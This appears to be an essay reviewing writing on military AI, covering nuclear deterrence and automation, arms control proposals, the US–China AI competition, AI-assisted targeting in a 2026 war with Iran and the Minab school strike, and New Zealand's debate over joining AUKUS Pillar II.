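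In the 2018 post, Steff reported that an unnamed person he talked to called keeping humans "in the loop" a "pipe dream". He did not fully endorse that view, but he did think many of these technologies were heading towards more autonomy. For nuclear launches, the remark looks wrong so far. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. The problem Petrov avoided can still arise, because a person can make the final decision and yet depend entirely on what the software reports.

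### Which states might take the risk

Horowitz doubts that militaries will readily hand nuclear decisions to software, because they want their weapons to work and leaders want to control escalation themselves. He expects the exceptions to be states that lack confidence in their second-strike capability, since they have the most to gain from a faster or more automatic response. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan fit this description. He also thinks autocrats might prefer machines to soldiers who could refuse an order.

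A rival's better detection makes a state less confident that its nuclear forces will survive, which makes risky automation more attractive. AI tracking could be dangerous even if it doesn't work, because the state only has to believe that its rival can find its weapons. Similarly, in Steff's account of missile defence, Russia and China reacted to what American defences might become.

Horowitz concedes that there isn't yet the evidence to test this theory. American caution fits it, since the United States is confident in its submarines, but also fits the simpler explanation that the Pentagon is slow to approve software it can't fully test.

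He also expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about the right amount. Too little trust is also dangerous, because officers might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. The pattern is less reassuring if the technology changes quickly, since officers who have learned one system's weaknesses may have to start again with its replacement.

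### What a large lead in AI could change

The best recent case that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker must do:

- prevent launch on warning;
- find and destroy the submarines;
- find and destroy the mobile launchers;
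- destroy the silos;
- intercept any surviving missiles;
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

He argues that deterrence has survived because the systems that could defeat it cost too much, not because they are physically impossible. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country well ahead in AI could then afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices for new missiles.

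This is Kent's cost comparison in reverse, and the argument depends on how far costs fall. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million, and the cost of the interceptor that stops it falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut he forecasts would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and the attacker can add decoys that cost much less.

Even a tenfold cut in costs is ambitious on his figures. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales take 21–22%. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by about 50–70%, so the rest of the saving would have to come from production. He has some evidence that it could. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

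Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, because the defender can respond more cheaply than the attacker can prepare. They are least sure about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a "letter of last resort", which may instruct the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

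Their confidence depends on the defender having time to respond. Orbiting interceptors and ocean sensors would take years to build, and a rival could watch them being built. Better software for analysing existing intelligence might give no such warning, so it is the more worrying route to a sudden advantage, although it cannot locate a submarine that no sensor has detected.

Rapid progress is also more plausible than it was. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers on average expected it to be about 45 years before software could do mathematical research. Pimpale notes that by 2026 OpenAI had made discoveries in mathematics and physics. Winter-Levy accepts that very fast progress could create dangerous windows of opportunity, but expects testing, military bureaucracy and leaders' fear of being wrong to slow any attempt to exploit them.

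The defender's responses carry risks even if they work. Winter-Levy points out that driving launchers faster makes accidents more likely, and that delegating launch authority weakens control. Building more warheads and decoys would also amount to an arms race. Steff's claim that AI undermines strategic stability could therefore be right even if deterrence holds.

### Whether it matters who has the technology

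Kroenig objects to treating every nuclear power alike. He argues that the United States and its allies want to preserve the international order, so their new technology would mostly reinforce stability. Russia and China, he says, want to revise it and might use a military advantage to seize territory in eastern Europe or invade Taiwan. The United States could then enter the war, which might turn nuclear. On this view, an AI system that helps China win a conventional battle is more dangerous than an American one that tracks Chinese missiles.

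He also challenges the idea that a state would fire its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them, since it would have other choices and starting a nuclear war would be the most damaging of them. He adds that clear superiority may be more peaceful than parity because rivals have less doubt about who would win.

Kroenig is right that we can't predict who will attack whom from technology alone, and Steff's list of technologies is of little help with this. But Kroenig's argument depends on Russia and China trusting American intentions, and the history of missile defence suggests that they won't. His point about choices is also weaker in a false alarm, when leaders may believe that a nuclear war has already begun.

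### Redesigning arms control

Older nuclear treaties limited things that inspectors could count, such as missiles and launchers. AI is much harder to limit this way. The software that finds a missile launcher may differ little from software that finds lorries, and an observer can't tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it. Steff's redesigned arms control would therefore have to restrict either the visible hardware around AI or what states do with it.

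Governments have started by making commitments about how they will act. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Horowitz does not list Russia among the states that have. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in that November they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

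In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The firebreaks would be the closest equivalent to a trading halt in financial markets. It is also hard to decide which systems such rules should cover. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* counts over 100 nuclear command systems in the US Air Force alone, and many ordinary military networks feed into the wider nuclear enterprise.

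Horowitz proposes an agreement to share information about autonomous systems and their accidents, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. He thinks the original agreement reduced the danger only slightly. States that doubt their second-strike capability may also refuse to give up automatic launch, though their signatures would matter most.

None of these measures would stop a state from using AI to hunt its rival's submarines and mobile launchers. Limits on interceptors or surveillance satellites might help, since other states can see both. Pimpale objects that the leading country would have no reason to accept such limits, but they could also make that country safer. If its rival responds to its lead by putting more missiles on launch on warning, a false alarm in the rival's capital could start a war that destroys the leading country's cities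 too. Kroenig wants arms control to preserve the existing distribution of power, which China and Russia are unlikely to accept.

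## AI and the military balance between the United States and China

AI could also shift the distribution of power by making one country's conventional forces much better than another's, even without affecting nuclear weapons. Steff took this up in *Emerging Technologies and International Security*, the 2020 volume he edited with Burton and Soare. The book is organized around a slightly modified version of the three levels in Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War*, which looked for the causes of war in human nature, the make-up of states and the international system. The first part covers relations between states, the second covers the state itself, and the third covers the state's dealings with society, including threats such as deepfakes and 3D-printed guns.

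İlgi Doğa Albasar's 2023 review of the volume by Steff and colleagues discusses Steff and Abbasi's chapter on the US–China balance together with one by James Johnson, so it is not always clear which chapter an argument comes from. In Albasar's account, the two chapters describe an American defence community that expects AI to transform the distribution of power and fears that the United States will lose its lead to China. They also question the popular comparison with the space race, which had only two contestants. An AI race would have many serious competitors, because AI should narrow the technological gap between the great powers, and between them and advanced smaller countries.

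In his chapter on small states, Steff warns that if these states assume AI will be cheap and easy to buy, they may become dependent on the major powers, and the system could become bipolar after all. This could happen even if AI strengthens small states' forces. A small country that buys good targeting software has stronger forces than before, but it is less free to defy the seller if it needs the seller's updates and chips to keep the software working.

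Albasar complained that much of the military AI the book discusses was not yet in full use, which made many of its arguments hypothetical. The criticism was fair, but there is now more evidence.

### The contest in 2018 and now

In the 2018 blog post, Steff wrote that AI was "in the position nuclear weapons were 80 years ago". Eighty years earlier, in 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, but no country had a nuclear weapon. The comparison captures the fear of being left behind by a discovery whose military value is still uncertain, but it is a poor guide to how AI spreads. A nuclear weapon needs rare material that few organisations other than governments can produce, whereas private businesses were leading the development of AI, as Steff noted in the same post.

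Steff thought the United States was badly organised for the competition. Its agencies had different priorities, and no official had the authority to set an AI strategy for all of them. The military bought equipment slowly and preferred to develop it in-house, and much of its new money was going to tanks and ships. China had published a national plan in 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its government had more control over private companies, and Steff wrote that China could act "like a symphony". Steff also wrote that it might take a shock like the Soviet launch of Sputnik to unite the American government and industry.

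He was less sure in his interview with the Asia Media Centre a few weeks later, calling it "an open question" whether the decentralised American system or the more hierarchical Chinese one would gain the advantage. So far the decentralised system has produced the strongest public models. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), ranked the American company Anthropic's model first. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led that group in early December.

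Divided agencies evidently did not stop American firms from getting ahead. But their lead is short, and Steff had given one reason to expect that, which is that companies make the most money by selling to the whole world and so have little incentive to reserve their best products for the Pentagon. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the algorithms that militaries want may also closely resemble civilian ones. In that case they would spread quickly, as steel and chemical production did in the late 19th century, and a first mover would struggle to keep its advantage.

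### Why better models need not mean stronger forces

A lead of a few months is shorter than the time most armed forces need to bring a new system into service. Suppose, for illustration, that country A develops a model six months before country B, but A's military takes four years to field a new model and B's takes three. B would then field its equivalent model six months before A. Steff's complaint about slow military purchasing could therefore still matter, even though he was too pessimistic about American innovation.

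In the chapter *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, RAND researcher Black (2026) treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies. Its effect on the military balance depends on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology. A targeting program, for instance, needs recent intelligence, communications that an enemy can't easily jam, and enough missiles left to hit the targets it finds, however good the model is.

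Black also counts talent, data and computing power among the things that make a country competitive. The United States has tried to restrict China's computing power by working with Japan and the Netherlands to stop exports of the most advanced chips to the country. These export controls probably do more to slow the training of the largest Chinese models than to stop the Chinese military from using existing models.

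*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) examined the rapid push by China's military, the People's Liberation Army, to adopt AI. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where the three work, had also published a study of thousands of requests that the Chinese military sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Such requests are weak evidence of what a military can do, because they mainly show what it lacks. Chinese and foreign analysts have mostly judged that the People's Liberation Army was still struggling with the reforms it needs to use AI well, so central direction does not seem to have solved the adoption problem either.

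Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, warns that the United States and China could "win the race but lose security", as each answers the other's deployments with its own. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each country wants to protect what it has and also hopes that AI will change the balance in its favour. Steff's work on missile defence implies that the remedy is to convince a rival that one's intentions are defensive. If Qi is right, that would help less here, because both countries' intentions are only partly defensive.

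As a modest first step, Qi proposes a US–China channel for checking whether a strange event involving AI is real, faked or spreading. The two sides would exchange basic facts, such as when the event happened and what they had done to contain it, and leave the question of blame for later.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Whether AI makes attacking easier than defending is a separate question from how much AI each country has. Albasar's review attributes no view on this to Steff or Abbasi. Black lists a changed offence–defence balance among the possible effects of military AI, along with faster proliferation and stronger non-state groups, but the chapter's abstract does not predict whether attackers or defenders would gain.

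According to an article in War on the Rocks (2019), if AI favours the attacker, states will be more able to use force and more afraid of others using it, which makes arms races and war more likely. If AI favours the defender, it could be stabilising. The article's two examples, drone swarms and software that finds flaws in other software, could each help either side. An attacker can use a newly found flaw to break into a network, while a defender can use the same software to find and repair it, so the advantage may go to whoever acts faster.

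Taiwan shows why there may be no general answer to whether AI favours the attacker or the defender. A Chinese invasion fleet would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of open water, and AI that helps sensors and cheap drones find ships would make the crossing more dangerous, which helps the defender. But China could use similar systems to find the American ships coming to Taiwan's aid. AI might therefore make ships on both sides easier to sink, which would make the island harder to seize and harder to rescue.

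Some scholars doubt that the balance has much influence on war. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, studied railways, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, and concluded that technology occasionally favours one side but that perceptions of the balance "have little effect on the likelihood of war". Four cases can't rule out an effect from AI. The finding also concerns only the outbreak of war, so states might still spend heavily on weapons because they fear a rival's technology, as Steff argued they did with missile defence.

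### Maven and the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best evidence so far of what military AI does in a large campaign. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, was at the centre of the American effort. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, describes how Maven combined hundreds of intelligence sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's Claude provided additional reasoning.

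American forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. AI also helped protect American forces. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said intelligence about threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

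Two private companies' products were part of the main targeting system in a major war, so the American military can adopt commercial AI when it wants to. This is very different from the slow, inward-looking Pentagon that Steff described in 2018.

The errors were serious too. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and says press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says an unreleased review reportedly found that old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven all contributed, so its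 headline overstates the role of AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Even if that is correct, the system as a whole may still have failed, because software can work as designed and still process a wrong record. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, traces the basic problem to a military record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. Outsiders also cannot easily establish what each component did. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

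Speed alone probably doesn't explain the school strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, says operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. But militaries usually prepare much of an opening day's target list in advance, so someone may have had weeks to check the school. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, offers what looks like a better explanation. In his experience, such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures "can speed up that type of error".

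Speed also increases the number of mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. If one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong place, this campaign's 13,000 strikes in less than six weeks would have produced about 13 such mistakes. Investigators would have to compare similar strikes with and without Maven to find out whether it raised or lowered the error rate. People made terrible errors before AI, as when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm rose after the military introduced it, but the timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase.

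Fast targeting did not win the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". China would be a much harder opponent than Iran, better able to jam communications and destroy the satellites that a system like Maven depends on. The same software would therefore probably perform worse in a war over Taiwan than it did against Iran.

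### New Zealand and AUKUS

Steff has applied these ideas mainly to New Zealand, and he became more pessimistic about its prospects. In 2018 he told the Asia Media Centre that AI would be for sale on the international market almost at once, and that New Zealand could lead the world in applying it because AI needs no massive industrial base. In the blog post he suggested that the country find out which technologies its partners lacked the time to develop, and supply one. By the end of that year he believed New Zealand's military was unprepared for the speed of change, according to RNZ (2018). In 2020 he warned about small states that expect AI to be cheap and easy to buy, a warning that applies to his own earlier optimism.

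Steff thinks New Zealand should join Pillar II of AUKUS, the security pact of Australia, Britain and the United States. Pillar I provides Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II shares other advanced technologies, including AI, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. Steff argued in *The Strategic Case for New Zealand to Join AUKUS*, published in The Diplomat in April 2023, that countries that adopt these technologies fastest will have the advantage in a future war, and that New Zealand can't develop them alone. In his view, without access its forces couldn't keep up with its allies or even use their communication channels, and it might eventually lose its place in Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership with the three AUKUS countries and Canada.

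He also thought the offer might not last, since Washington had already pressed its allies to reject Chinese 5G equipment and could share other technology only with its friends. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he added that AUKUS deters China by raising the risks and losses it would face if it used force, and that New Zealand could make a small contribution.

On a BusinessDesk podcast in early 2025, Steff compared armies that fail to modernise to those that rode "cavalry into battle against tanks", and said there might be very little competition between advanced militaries and the rest. The Iran war partly supports this, since Iran could not stop the strikes but could still make the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous for most shipping. New Zealand is also unlikely to fight a major power alone, so the more practical danger is that its ships and aircraft can't exchange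 data with Australia's, which would matter even in disaster relief.

Opponents say joining AUKUS would end New Zealand's independent foreign policy, tie it to an American effort to contain China and be hard to reconcile with its non-nuclear commitments. Steff acknowledges that there is also an economic risk. About 30% of New Zealand's exports went to China when he wrote the Diplomat article, and Beijing had punished Australia, Norway, Sweden and South Korea economically in earlier disputes. He called siding with the United States and Australia a long-term bet, and joining AUKUS only one of the options.

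Sinclair (2025), in *Why New Zealand should not join AUKUS Pillar II*, opposes joining for a different reason. Sinclair argues that New Zealand's influence in the Pacific comes from its Māori and Pacific identity, and that an Anglo-American pact would undermine that influence. In one study, 63% of Tongans named New Zealand as the partner they trusted most, ahead of Australia, the United States and China. This shows that New Zealand has trust to lose, but not that sharing technology with Australia would reduce it, because the study measured trust in the country rather than reactions to AUKUS.

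New Zealand also has other ways to get the technology, which weakens Steff's description of AUKUS as a package deal. The Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia and New Zealand cooperate on defence science* (2026) reports a new agreement between the two countries on defence innovation. More significantly, New Zealand has joined Project Arcadia, an American-led plan for a shared battlefield command system among the Five Eyes countries, though its cabinet had yet to approve the money, according to the Otago Daily Times' *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting* (2026).

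Steff (2026) argued in *New Zealand's Strategic (in)Security*, which announced a lecture in Wellington in October 2026, that the country has fewer choices than it thinks and less time to make them. Arcadia may be an example. It would address Steff's worry about incompatible forces without AUKUS but also make New Zealand more dependent on an American system, as the 2020 chapter warned. The project aims to match the speed of attacks in the Iran war, so New Zealand would need its own people to check the targets it is asked to help strike.
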